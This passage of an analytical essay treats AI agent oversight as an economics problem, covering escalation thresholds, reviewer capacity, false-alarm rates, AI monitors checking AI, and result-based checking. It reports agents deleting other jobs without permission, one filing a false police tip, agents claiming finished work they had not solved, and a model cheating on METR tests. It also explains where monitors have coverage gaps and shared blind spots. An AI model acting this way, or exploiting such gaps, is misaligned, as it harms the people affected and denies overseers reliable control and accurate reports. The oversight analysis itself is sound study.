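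Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, get a similar result from a queueing model in which reviewers also choose how long to spend on each piece of AI output. They assume that the chance of an error remaining after r minutes of review is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the chance of an error before review, p∞ is the part that no amount of review would remove, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Each minute removes less risk than the one before. As the queue grows, reviewers who want to keep total costs down let more low- and medium-risk work through unchecked, and they also spend less time on the risky work they do check.

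For example, suppose an error costs $100, review could eventually find every error, and κ is 0.5 per minute. If a minute of the reviewer's time is worth $1, the best review of a draft with a 10% chance of error takes 3.2 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Raising the value of a minute to $3.33 shortens the best review to 49 seconds, which catches a third of errors, and raises the lowest chance of error worth checking from 2% to 6.7%.

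In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, escaped errors can return to the same team as correction work. When most of the harm from an error is the time reviewers spend correcting it, the error does more harm when their time is scarce, so the threshold for escalation should rise less. A team that ignores this may spend more time on corrections than it saves by reviewing fewer cases.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* counts reviewers' fatigue as another downside of escalating a case. The best threshold for escalation then depends on how many cases the reviewers have already handled, and a rule tuned only to classify single actions accurately will tend to escalate too many.

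Agents that share one person can account for the demands on that person's attention if the system penalizes them for asking questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that can search for missing information themselves, carry on with other work, or put a question to a shared human who answers at most one question at a time. Each answer delays every other task in the queue, and adding a task can change which of two others the person should answer first. With the penalty, agents search more and ask less when the person's attention is scarce. The paper recommends coordinating the questions centrally, though in its case study coordination made little difference when the person answered immediately.

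A low number of questions isn't a good target in itself. When agents in the model can withdraw questions they have since resolved, they ask more often, yet the total cost falls. Rewarding agents for asking less would discourage this useful behaviour.

### Garicano's knowledge hierarchy

Escalation can also explain why organisations have layers of management. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, starts from the difficulty of matching each problem with someone who knows how to solve it. Production workers learn to deal with the easiest or most common problems, and specialists deal with the rest. In a simple version of the model:

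1. Each worker meets one problem per period and can solve a share F(z) of problems alone, where z is how much the worker has learned.
2. The worker takes the remaining share, 1 − F(z), to a manager.
3. The manager spends a fraction h of a period on each problem, including those the manager turns out to be unable to solve.
4. Unsolved problems go up to the next layer.

A manager with n workers receives n(1 − F(z)) problems per period, which take hn(1 − F(z)) of the manager's time. The manager is fully occupied when this equals one, so the largest possible span is

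n = 1 / (h(1 − F(z)))

If each problem passed up takes a manager a tenth of a period and workers solve 80% alone, the manager can support 50 workers. If the workers learn to solve 90%, the manager can support 100.

Better workers also change which problems managers see. Suppose the managers can solve 96% of all problems, including those that never reach them. When workers solve 80%, managers solve 16 of every 20 problems they receive. When workers solve 90%, managers solve only six of every ten, because workers now handle more of the easy ones. The person above the managers still receives 4% of all problems and can support 250 workers in either case. The managers would have to learn more to reduce that person's load. *Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, which applies later versions of this theory to French firms, describes the same movement of problems between layers.

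At the example firm, an agent takes an action every 7.2 minutes of the reviewers' working day and a review takes three minutes, so h is about 0.42. One reviewer can support 200 agents only if the agents handle 98.8% of actions alone. If better agents handled 99.4%, the span would rise to 400 agents. But the remaining cases would probably be harder, and if they took six minutes each to review, the span would fall back to 200. A firm that plans its staffing from today's average review time may therefore overestimate how many agents it can add as they improve.

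### False alarms

Garicano's formula counts how many cases people receive, but a firm also needs to know how many of those cases deserve their attention. Suppose the example firm's escalation rule catches 90% of the 50 bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the other 49,950. It sends reviewers 45 bad actions and about 500 good ones, or 545 cases a day, of which 8% are bad. The reviewers can handle 600. Small changes in the rule make a large difference:

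| Bad actions caught | Good actions flagged | Cases a day | Share of cases that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 545 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 2% | 1,044 | 4.3% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 290 | 13.8% |

At 2%, the rule sends the reviewers 1,044 cases, but they can examine only 600. If they choose those at random, they see only about 26 of the 45 bad actions. The rule that catches 80% would send them 40 bad actions and leave half their time free, so it is better for this firm even though it seems to be the weaker detector.

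If the rule catches 90% of bad actions, reviewers can keep up only if it wrongly flags no more than about 1.1% of good ones. If the firm doubled its agents, that limit would fall to about 0.5%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm the review queue when most actions are harmless, and that overall accuracy is especially misleading in that case. At the example firm, a rule that never escalated anything would be 99.9% accurate, while the rule that finds 45 of the 50 bad actions is 99.0% accurate.

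The book recommends treating escalation as a budget, in which cases compete for reviewers' limited attention as they arrive. Its author concedes that the benefit to reviewers is still unproven, having measured neither the time they spent nor the defects they missed.

### Who controls the threshold

In Garicano's model, workers know when they can't solve a problem. An AI agent that judges its own uncertainty may be wrong about whether it can, and its mistakes then determine which cases people see.

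DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight language models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment was toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass it to a person. If an error costs c_w and a person's labour costs c_l, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below

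1 − c_l / c_w

An agent can use the earlier threshold rule to decide when to escalate. At the example firm, where a review costs $3 and an error costs $100, an agent should escalate unless it is at least 97% sure it is right.

To separate the models' willingness to act from their confidence, the researchers told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was for each case. They then estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. Thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two other models, meaning that a straight line fitted to their choices stayed above a 50% escalation rate even at perfect accuracy. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. A firm that switched between the two could therefore unintentionally change how many cases its people received.

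Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The tests used fairly small or older models and simple two-way choices, so the figures may not apply to the best current agents.

Training helped a great deal with one part of the problem, which is applying the threshold once the model's accuracy is known. A small model that learned to write out the expected costs made the right choice almost every time, including on a type of decision it had not seen in training. But the researchers still supplied the accuracy figure. When they removed it, the model made one up and its score dropped to about 84%.

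In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for agents that hand tasks to other agents. The extra loss from bad escalation decisions depends mainly on how well the agent's confidence matches its success rate, and it is worst when the agent is confident and wrong. Having agents escalate more readily does little to prevent these errors. An agent that is 99.9% sure of a mistaken refund will proceed under any threshold that doesn't send people more cases than they have time to review.

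Training may give agents an incentive to ask for help too rarely or too often. If developers reward an agent for completing tasks without help, it may learn to act in cases where a careful employee would have checked. If they penalize errors but not questions, it could send almost everything to a person.

The principal can avoid these problems by setting fixed rules, such as requiring approval for every payment above $500. But a rule covers only the cases its author thought of. This one wouldn't stop an agent from changing a supplier's bank details, because that isn't a payment, and the firm's next routine payment might then go to the wrong account. Reid and colleagues recommend that people continue to review actions that are irreversible, high-impact, external, novel or low-confidence, while automated policy handles low-risk, reversible ones. The first three are fairly easy to write into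 rules. But to recognise a novel case, the system has to detect that none of its existing categories fit.

A firm could let the agent add cases to the queue but never remove any that the fixed rules select. Cases covered by the rules would then reach a person even when the agent is overconfident, and the agent may flag new kinds of case that the rules miss. Combining the two methods sends reviewers more cases than either alone, so the firm has to check that they can keep up.

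The developer also helps set the threshold. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent instead of treating it as an inevitable result of greater ability. For example, Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode to never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. Customers can add their own prohibitions, and administrators can turn auto mode off. A user can still leave auto mode or run a forbidden command by hand.

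### How thresholds drift

A threshold can rise through a series of small decisions that nobody would have made all at once. Suppose the example firm's reviewers check the 200 cases at 10% risk and the 400 at 4%, and a manager raises the threshold from 3% to 5% to clear a backlog. The queue disappears, and the share of reviewed cases that are bad rises from 6% to 10%, so the reviewers seem to be using their time better. But the 16 bad actions a day among the cases at 4% now go through, and they don't appear in the review figures. Everything the manager can see suggests that the change worked, which makes the next increase easier.

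Users of Claude Code have relaxed their own settings in a similar way. Anthropic found in June 2026 that the share of users with rules letting shell commands run without asking was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A user who clicks "don't ask again" on a busy afternoon may still have the setting months later. Some of these rules are probably sensible, since many commands are harmless, but the trend doesn't show whether users weighed the risks or were tired of prompts.

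Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and level of risk. If cases exceed it, the system must slow the agents, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. To detect trouble early, the firm would track how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how often they catch planted errors. Under this limit, extra volume leads to delays or higher wages that the firm can see, whereas raising the threshold for escalation would hide the resulting harm by leaving it unreviewed.

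Another option is to reduce the harm an action can do. Anthropic offers a sandbox where an agent can work without reaching the rest of the system. Fewer actions then need approval, though somebody has to configure each new capability.

Random checks just below the threshold can show whether raising it was a mistake. If the example firm reviews 20 of the 400 cases scored at 4% risk each day, it should find about 16 bad ones in 20 working days. If it finds 32, the risk score is probably out of date and the cases let through are doing about twice as much harm as the manager believed. Sampling just below the threshold reveals this sooner than sampling all unflagged actions, but it doesn't replace the wider sample.

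### Practice in 2026

As users gain experience with an agent, they seem to approve fewer actions manually and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on the company's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%.

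Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. The figures are consistent with that, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Not every interruption is oversight, either. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

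Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request. Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting, the reason closest to the purpose of an escalation threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions it took without asking.

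Among the agents that customers had built, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. This may be because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both percentages are upper limits.

Anthropic also estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At the example firm this would be 400 actions a day, which five reviewers could examine. This gives some support to the view that people can keep up if they review only the actions that matter most. However, nearly half of the actions in the sample came from software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. At a firm that mainly sends payments and letters, a much larger share of actions would be irreversible.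 Some reversible actions also do harm before anyone reverses them.

Anthropic advises regulators not to require human approval of every action an agent takes, and suggests they focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from lighter rules, but the limited number of actions people can review supports the first part of its advice.

Claude Code's auto mode has a threshold for repeated blocks as well as one for single actions. When the classifier blocks a command, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking for manual approval. A run of blocks is a good reason to involve a person, because an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions may have misunderstood the task. Reaching the limit of 20 is weaker evidence of a problem in a long session. If the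 classifier wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands, an agent would reach the limit after about 2,000 commands even if it did nothing unusual.

The rule doesn't help with a harmful command that the classifier allows the first time. Once control returns to the user, the user has to review routine commands as well as suspicious ones. In that situation, Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Users might pay more attention just after a series of blocks, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test this. A prompt that showed the blocked commands together, along with what the agent was trying to do, would give the user a better chance of seeing what had gone wrong.

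## AI systems as reviewers of other AI systems

In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier checks commands so that the user doesn't have to. A firm could extend this by having automated reviewers, which are AI systems or other programs, check everything its agents do. If these reviewers are good enough, people's reading speed no longer limits oversight. This is probably the most serious objection to the claim that human attention is now the main limit on monitoring.

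### The case for automated review

When a program checks every action, the expression for monitoring cost gains a third term:

monitoring cost ≈ rN + gN + whn

Here g is the computing cost of one automated check. Assuming a price of one cent, the example firm would pay $500 a day to check all 50,000 actions, compared with $150,000 for human reviewers. The new term still grows with the number of actions, but the firm can buy more computing on the day it starts more agents, which is faster than it can add reviewers.

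An automated reviewer doesn't tire, and it can read the whole record of a 12-hour task. It can also check an action before it takes effect, so a firm can prevent harm that a person would have found days later.

Code review provides some evidence of how much an AI reviewer adds. Anthropic ran its Claude code reviewer on earlier changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat site, before they reached users. All of these bugs had got past the engineers and whatever checks the company used at the time, so the reviewer's catch rate on ordinary bugs could be much higher.

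The estimate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that flagged every change would have caught all the bugs. It also comes from code that Anthropic credits to its engineers, whereas Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. A Claude reviewer may be worse at spotting Claude's mistakes than people's.

### From a billion decisions to 50 cases

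In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed figures that AI developers could publish regularly, including some on how well they oversee their agents. As an example, the company released its own figures, which describe two monitoring systems. An online monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. An offline system reads transcripts of what agents did and looks for problems that develop gradually or across several agents. The table combines the figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* with the flagging rate that Business Today reports.

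| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working at any one time, August | about 30,000 | |
| Decisions the online monitor checked, August | over 1 billion | |
| Decisions it blocked, August | about 21,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts the offline system flagged, per week | about 100,000 | 1 or 2 in 1,000 of those it read |
| Cases sent to people, per week | about 50 | 1 in 2,000 |

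The number of blocked decisions follows from the rate. The flagging rate implies that the offline system reads 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people see about one transcript in every 1 to 2 million. The two systems count different things over different periods, so the 50 cases are not what remains of the billion decisions.

AI review saves a great deal of human attention. At the example firm's three minutes per case, checking a billion decisions would take people 50 million hours, or a month's work for more than 400,000 reviewers. Reading just the flagged transcripts would take 167 reviewers. Ten people could handle fifty cases a week even if each case took a full working day.

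How many bad actions the monitors missed is a separate matter, and the funnel can't settle it. If p is the share of decisions that are bad, c the monitor's catch rate and f the share of good decisions it wrongly blocks, then

share blocked = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Anthropic's block rate doesn't reveal how many decisions were bad, what share of those the monitor caught, or how often it blocked good ones. If 10,000 of the billion decisions were bad, the 21,000 blocks could include all of them along with 11,000 false alarms. If 200,000 were bad, the monitor missed at least 179,000, even if every block was correct. Anthropic's proposed measures of oversight don't supply the missing figures. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* lists them as how much activity is monitored, how long review takes and how often the monitors flag something. A monitor that checked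 everything within seconds would do well on all three even if it missed most bad actions.

The offline system can also lose serious cases at each step, because a case reaches a person only if the monitor flags it and the later automated review ranks it near the top. If each step keeps 80% of the serious cases, people see 64% of them. Mint describes the 50 as the highest-priority cases, which suggests a ranking with a cutoff. If Anthropic sets the cutoff there because its staff can't read more, attention still limits oversight, but at a later stage. As with an escalation threshold, checking cases just below the cutoff would show whether it leaves out serious ones.

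Some activity never enters the review process. The figure of 100% applies to agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report on February to July, lists much lower rates for some offline monitoring. One monitor read a quarter of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools.

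The blogger also describes an agent that worked on a sensitive computing cluster for an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored offline. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents without permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff learned about the agents from the damage. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

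In another case, an agent filed a false tip about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police website on July 18, 2026, during an automated test on randomly chosen sites. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police had intercepted the tip as spam before it reached investigators. It's unclear whether this agent ran on the platform with the online monitor, so the case isn't evidence that the monitor missed something. Still, detection can take more than two months even at a company with extensive automated monitoring.

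### Why a second checker may add little

A second automated reviewer can catch bad actions that the first misses, but how much it helps depends on how often both miss the same ones. Suppose each misses 11% of bad actions, as Claude Code's classifier did in the experiment with planted commands. If their misses are independent, both will miss about 1.2% of bad actions (11% of 11%).

Now suppose that about half of each reviewer's misses come from faults that no copy of the model recognises, and the rest are chance lapses. The shared blind spots make up 5.5% of bad actions, and each copy misses 5.8% of the others by chance. With k copies, the share that gets past all of them is

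share missed = 0.055 + 0.945 × 0.058^k

| Reviewers | Missed if independent | Missed with shared blind spots | Bad actions missed per day at the example firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 5.8% | 0.6 or 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.07 or 2.8 |

If a second copy of the reviewer repeats the first one's misses about half the time, nearly 6% of bad actions still go undetected. That is almost five times the share the firm would expect if it assumed the two copies missed things independently. A third copy barely lowers the share, and ten more would not lower it further.

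Errors can overlap even between very different reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, presumably because some commands looked harmless. Two copies of one model have more in common than a person and a classifier, and the overlap matters most when the agent is also a copy of that model. If an agent misreads an ambiguous policy and issues a wrong refund, a reviewer that is a copy of the agent may read the policy the same way and approve the refund. The offline monitors that ai.rud.is lists are all versions of Claude, as are many of the agents they watch.

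Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence" because the systems' shared blind spots spread through everything they approve. A manager who knows that nobody has checked an action may treat it with caution, for example by delaying a payment or limiting its size. The manager may drop these precautions once an automated reviewer has approved the action, and if the reviewer missed a fault, the firm is worse off than with no review. Catalini and colleagues also expect agents to produce more and more work that does well on whatever the firm measures but isn't what its owners wanted. A reviewer that uses the same measures would approve that work.

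Evidence on AI performance can have the same problem. Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, based on whether the user had needed to correct the work, so a session with an error that neither the user nor the judge caught would count as a success. The rise is probably real, since the same kind of judge assessed both periods, but the 76% figure is less certain. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

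An AI reviewer may share blind spots with the system it reviews, so its reviews can mislead. How often they do depends on how much the two systems' errors overlap, which a firm can measure and reduce.

### Making the checkers less alike

The firm can use a different model for the second reviewer, and a weaker model may be a better choice than a second copy of the stronger one. If the weaker model misses 30% of bad actions but its misses are independent of the first reviewer's, the pair misses 3.3%, compared with 5.8% for two copies of the stronger model. Full independence is unlikely in practice because developers train their models on much of the same text. Two reviewers also give the same wrong answer if both see only the agent's own summary of its work, so giving them different records may help as much as using different models.

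A second reviewer also raises false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 1% of the example firm's good actions, and they rarely flag the same ones, people receive nearly 1,000 false alarms a day but have time to check only 600 cases. The firm could send people only the actions that both reviewers flag, but it would then miss the bad ones that only one reviewer caught.

It is far easier to measure the catch rate of an automated reviewer than that of people by planting known bad actions. The example firm needed 20 working days to collect 240 results on its staff, but it could test a program on 1,000 cases in an afternoon and estimate its catch rate to within about two percentage points. The result applies only to the kinds of fault in the test. If a model writes the test cases, it will probably leave out faults it can't recognise, so people should base some of the cases on real incidents.

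Planting known cases would also reveal when a reviewer has stopped working. According to ai.rud.is, classifiers that block dangerous biological requests were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for all traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models. The gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped their flags from being logged, so reviewers had nothing to look at. One planted request a day would have exposed the gap almost immediately. Anthropic later had another Claude model search the transcripts it still held. The model flagged 62 outside deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse among them. This is reassuring only to the extent that the second model would have recognised misuse.

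People can also reread a random sample of what the reviewer allowed, which can reveal kinds of fault that no one thought to plant. But this takes many hours when faults are rare. If an automated reviewer catches 89% of the example firm's bad actions, 600 perfect reviews of the actions it allowed would find a missed one about every 15 working days. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 47,000 allowed decisions was bad, Anthropic's staff would have to read about 141,000 of them and find nothing wrong. At three minutes each, that would take 59 reviewers a month.

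Those 141,000 decisions are only 0.014% of the billion, and the sample wouldn't need to grow if the company ran ten times as many agents. The objection is right about this, because the human attention needed to check a reviewer's error rate doesn't depend on the number of actions. But ten times as many actions at the same error rate do ten times as much harm. To keep the total harm constant, the company would have to show that the error rate was ten times lower, which takes a sample ten times as large. Automation therefore lets a company grow without adding human reviewers only if it accepts that the total harm may grow too.

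### Economists on supervising supervisors

A principal who hires a supervisor has to consider what the supervisor gains by staying silent. Jean Tirole studied this in a 1986 article on collusion in organisations. In his model, a worker's output depends on effort and on working conditions, which may be good or bad and are known to the worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the conditions and can hide it but can't forge it. When conditions are good, the worker would like to work less and blame bad conditions for the low output, and would pay the supervisor to hide any proof that conditions were good.

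To prevent this deal, the principal must offer the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to hide it. The principal can also reduce what the worker gains from the lie, for example by making pay depend less on the claimed conditions. Both remedies are costly, so a supervisor who can be bribed is worth less to the principal than an honest one.

Tirole's model, in which a worker bribes a supervisor to hide evidence, fits the suppliers of AI systems better than the systems themselves, which don't exchange money. Training that rewards both the agent and the reviewer for completed tasks could still make the reviewer lenient without any agreement between them. A company that sells both may benefit when the reviewer finds few faults, because customers then buy more agents. A customer could instead buy the reviewer from a competitor and pay for each confirmed fault. Someone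 would have to confirm each one, since an AI reviewer, unlike Tirole's supervisor, can produce convincing evidence of a fault that doesn't exist.

Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as those in the funnel. They could therefore check whether the monitors work, which outsiders can't do from the published totals. Tirole's analysis suggests asking who pays these evaluators and whether Anthropic can end their access after a critical report.

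David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) is about a monitor who might not bother to look. If the worker always behaves well, a monitor who reports that all is well without checking is always right. In Rahman's solution, the principal occasionally and secretly tells the worker to misbehave, and rewards the monitor for reporting it. The monitor can't tell when this will happen, so the monitor has to keep watching. For example, if the monitor values the effort of a check at $3 and one case in 50 contains a planted fault, the reward for finding one must be more than $150. The worker must not warn the monitor, who could then collect the reward without watching.

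An AI reviewer has no effort to save, but it may still learn to approve everything if developers reward it for each correct verdict, since approving everything would be right 99.9% of the time at the example firm. Including many known bad cases in the training corrects this. Rahman's planted faults therefore serve to train and test an AI reviewer, whereas they would motivate a human one.

### The work left for people

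An automated reviewer needs a standard to apply. It can check a refund against the firm's policy, but someone has to write the policy and decide whether a loyal customer can have an exception. The office vending machine lost money partly by giving discounts to people who asked for them. A reviewer told to keep customers happy could have approved every discount. The owner would have had to decide how much profit to give up for goodwill, and revise that decision as the business changed.

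People also have to check the AI reviewers by choosing test cases, rereading samples and trying to get harmful actions past them. A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, ai.rud.is reports. Anthropic has fixed some of them. Developers can automate parts of this work, but if the same model does all of it, any blind spots it has will remain.

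The time people have for this depends largely on false alarms. If an automated reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of good actions, people at the example firm would have time for only about 56 other reviews a day, compared with about 456 if it wrongly flagged 0.2%.

Some of the remaining time has to go to hard cases, such as actions on which two different models disagree, requests that the policy doesn't cover, and irreversible decisions. Reviewing disagreements uses attention efficiently because at least one model must be wrong, but it can't reveal faults that both models miss. If hard cases take 15 minutes each instead of three, the time for 456 ordinary reviews would cover about 91 hard ones.

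## Judging outcomes instead of actions

A firm with too few reviewers to follow its agents' actions can check the results instead. Suppose the example firm's agents take 100 actions to finish a job, such as settling a complaint or matching a supplier's invoices with payments. The 50,000 daily actions then complete 500 jobs. At three minutes per result, the five reviewers could check all 500 in 25 of their 30 hours, whereas they could check only 1.2% of the actions.

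People often delegate work and judge only the result. A homeowner tells a builder what the kitchen should look like and inspects the finished kitchen, without watching the builder cut each board. But the homeowner can't see bad wiring behind a new wall, and a firm that judges its agents by results can miss hidden faults in the same way.

### When economics favours checking results

Economists distinguish input monitoring, watching what an agent does, from output monitoring, measuring what it achieves. *Input Versus Output Monitoring* (Khalil and Lawarree, 1995) finds that the choice depends mainly on who is the residual claimant, the party that keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else. Input monitoring is more efficient when the principal is the residual claimant, and output monitoring is more efficient when the agent is. A principal who can choose both the residual claimant and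 the type of monitoring will keep the residual and monitor inputs.

An AI agent owns nothing, so the firm that runs it keeps the proceeds. Taken literally, the result therefore favours watching the agent's actions. But it comes from a model in which a party can gain something extra by keeping the proceeds, and an AI agent has no use for such a gain. The model may fit a supplier better. If a supplier charges for each settled complaint and keeps what remains after its computing costs, the customer has good reason to check the settlements rather than the steps that led to them.

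*The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) makes a stronger case for checking results. For example, a construction company knows how to do business in Canada, so it tells its project manager there what to do, checks that it gets done and pays a salary. It knows little about Armenia, so it lets its manager there make most of the decisions and ties pay to the project's profit.

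In the model, the agent knows how much each possible task would yield, while the principal knows only the average and the spread. Suppose there are two tasks whose yields are independent and normally distributed, with the same average and a standard deviation of σ. The better task then beats the average by about 0.56σ. To get this gain, the principal has to let the agent choose and pay for output, because an agent paid for effort would choose the task it liked best. If the agent's preferences are slight, delegation is worthwhile when

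0.56σ > extra cost of measuring output instead of effort

If measuring output costs $1,000 more, σ has to exceed about $1,770. With three tasks to choose from, the gain rises to 0.85σ and the threshold falls to about $1,180. Output monitoring therefore suits work that is uncertain and offers many possible approaches. AI agents often do such work, such as when a manager asks an agent to find out why a program runs slowly and can't list the right steps in advance.

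The evidence for human workers is mixed but leans towards Prendergast's view. Standard agency theory predicts less performance pay in risky settings, where such pay exposes workers to more bad luck. Yet the three studies of sharecropping in Prendergast's survey found that farmers kept a larger share of output where returns were riskier. Eleven studies of executives showed no clear pattern. Eight studies found that companies were more likely to franchise a shop when direct monitoring was expensive, for example because the shop was far from headquarters. Franchising gives the shop's operator strong rewards for results. A later test, *An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and the Delegation of Worker Authority*, also supports Prendergast's main prediction.

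The result can reverse if output is easier to distort in uncertain settings. In Prendergast's example, a surgeon whose pay depends on patients' death rates could lower the rate by turning away risky patients. Colleagues would find this harder to spot in experimental surgery than in routine appendectomies. AI agents' work on unfamiliar tasks may pose the same difficulty, since a manager who doesn't know the right steps may also not know how an agent could fake success.

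### Four conditions for relying on results

Checking results can replace most checking of actions if:

- people can check the result more cheaply than the work;
- the result arrives before the harm spreads;
- the principal can trace the result to the agent;
- the result measures what the principal wants.

The effort needed to check AI work varies widely. A program can test in seconds whether payments match invoices, but to check a market research report, a person may have to reread the sources, which can take almost as long as writing the report. An agent's own announcement that it has finished is quick to read but isn't evidence of success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run but solved the problem in only 44% of them, according to an outside check.

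Timing matters more when agents work fast. Suppose a fault shared by all the example firm's agents causes the usual 50 bad actions a day, each doing $100 of harm. Comparing accounts daily would reveal the fault after about $5,000 of losses. If it showed up only in monthly accounts, the losses would reach $100,000 over 20 working days. Even a daily check would come too late to stop an email that reveals a customer's medical history.

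It is hard to trace a result to an agent when luck and other people also affect the result. Suppose an agent's pricing mistake lowers a shop's sales by 2%, while the shop's monthly sales vary by about 10% for unrelated reasons. The owner would need about 100 months of sales to distinguish the mistake from chance. A chain with 200 similar shops could let the agent set prices in 100 of them, chosen at random, and compare their sales with the other shops' sales. The difference would probably be clear in about two months. Such trials are fairly easy to run with copies of an AI agent, but they help less with a project that a firm undertakes only once.

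### When effort moves to the measured task

A result may arrive quickly and be easy to check and trace, yet still leave out something the principal values. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when a job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them. They mention the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

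Suppose a worker divides the day between closing complaints, which the manager can count, and preventing repeat problems, which the manager can't. Both are essential, and the value of the day's work is $20 × hours spent closing × hours spent preventing. On a fixed wage, the worker is willing to work eight hours and divide them as the manager asks. With a bonus for each closed complaint, the worker stays for ten hours but spends all of them closing complaints.

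| Pay | Hours closing complaints | Hours preventing problems | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 4 | 4 | $320 |
| Bonus per closed complaint | 10 | 0 | $0 |

In this case, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract has no bonus at all, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They use the result to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a builder who rushes is less likely to get away with poor work.

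If the unmeasured task is valuable but not essential, a smaller reward may be best. For a worker who doesn't mind risk,

best reward per measured hour = B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ is the value of another hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one, and d is the number of unmeasured hours that each measured hour displaces. If B₁ is $50, B₂ is $40 and d is one half, the best reward is $30 instead of $50. If B₁ is still $50 but B₂ is $60 and d is one, the best reward is minus $10, so the principal should discourage the measured task.

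Training can affect an AI agent much as a bonus affects an employee, though the agent doesn't work longer to earn one. If developers train it on the number of complaints it closes, they strengthen whatever behaviour closes complaints, including vague replies that discourage customers from writing again. If the agent's steps are limited, using more on one task also leaves fewer for others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The example firm could judge one group of agents by whether invoices match payments, and have people read a sample of another group's letters to unhappy customers. They also point out that rules can replace incentives when performance is hard to measure. A firm that can't tell how much time an employee gives to its customers may do better to ban outside work than to pay a commission.

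### The same results scored three ways

METR (2026) ran into this kind of problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

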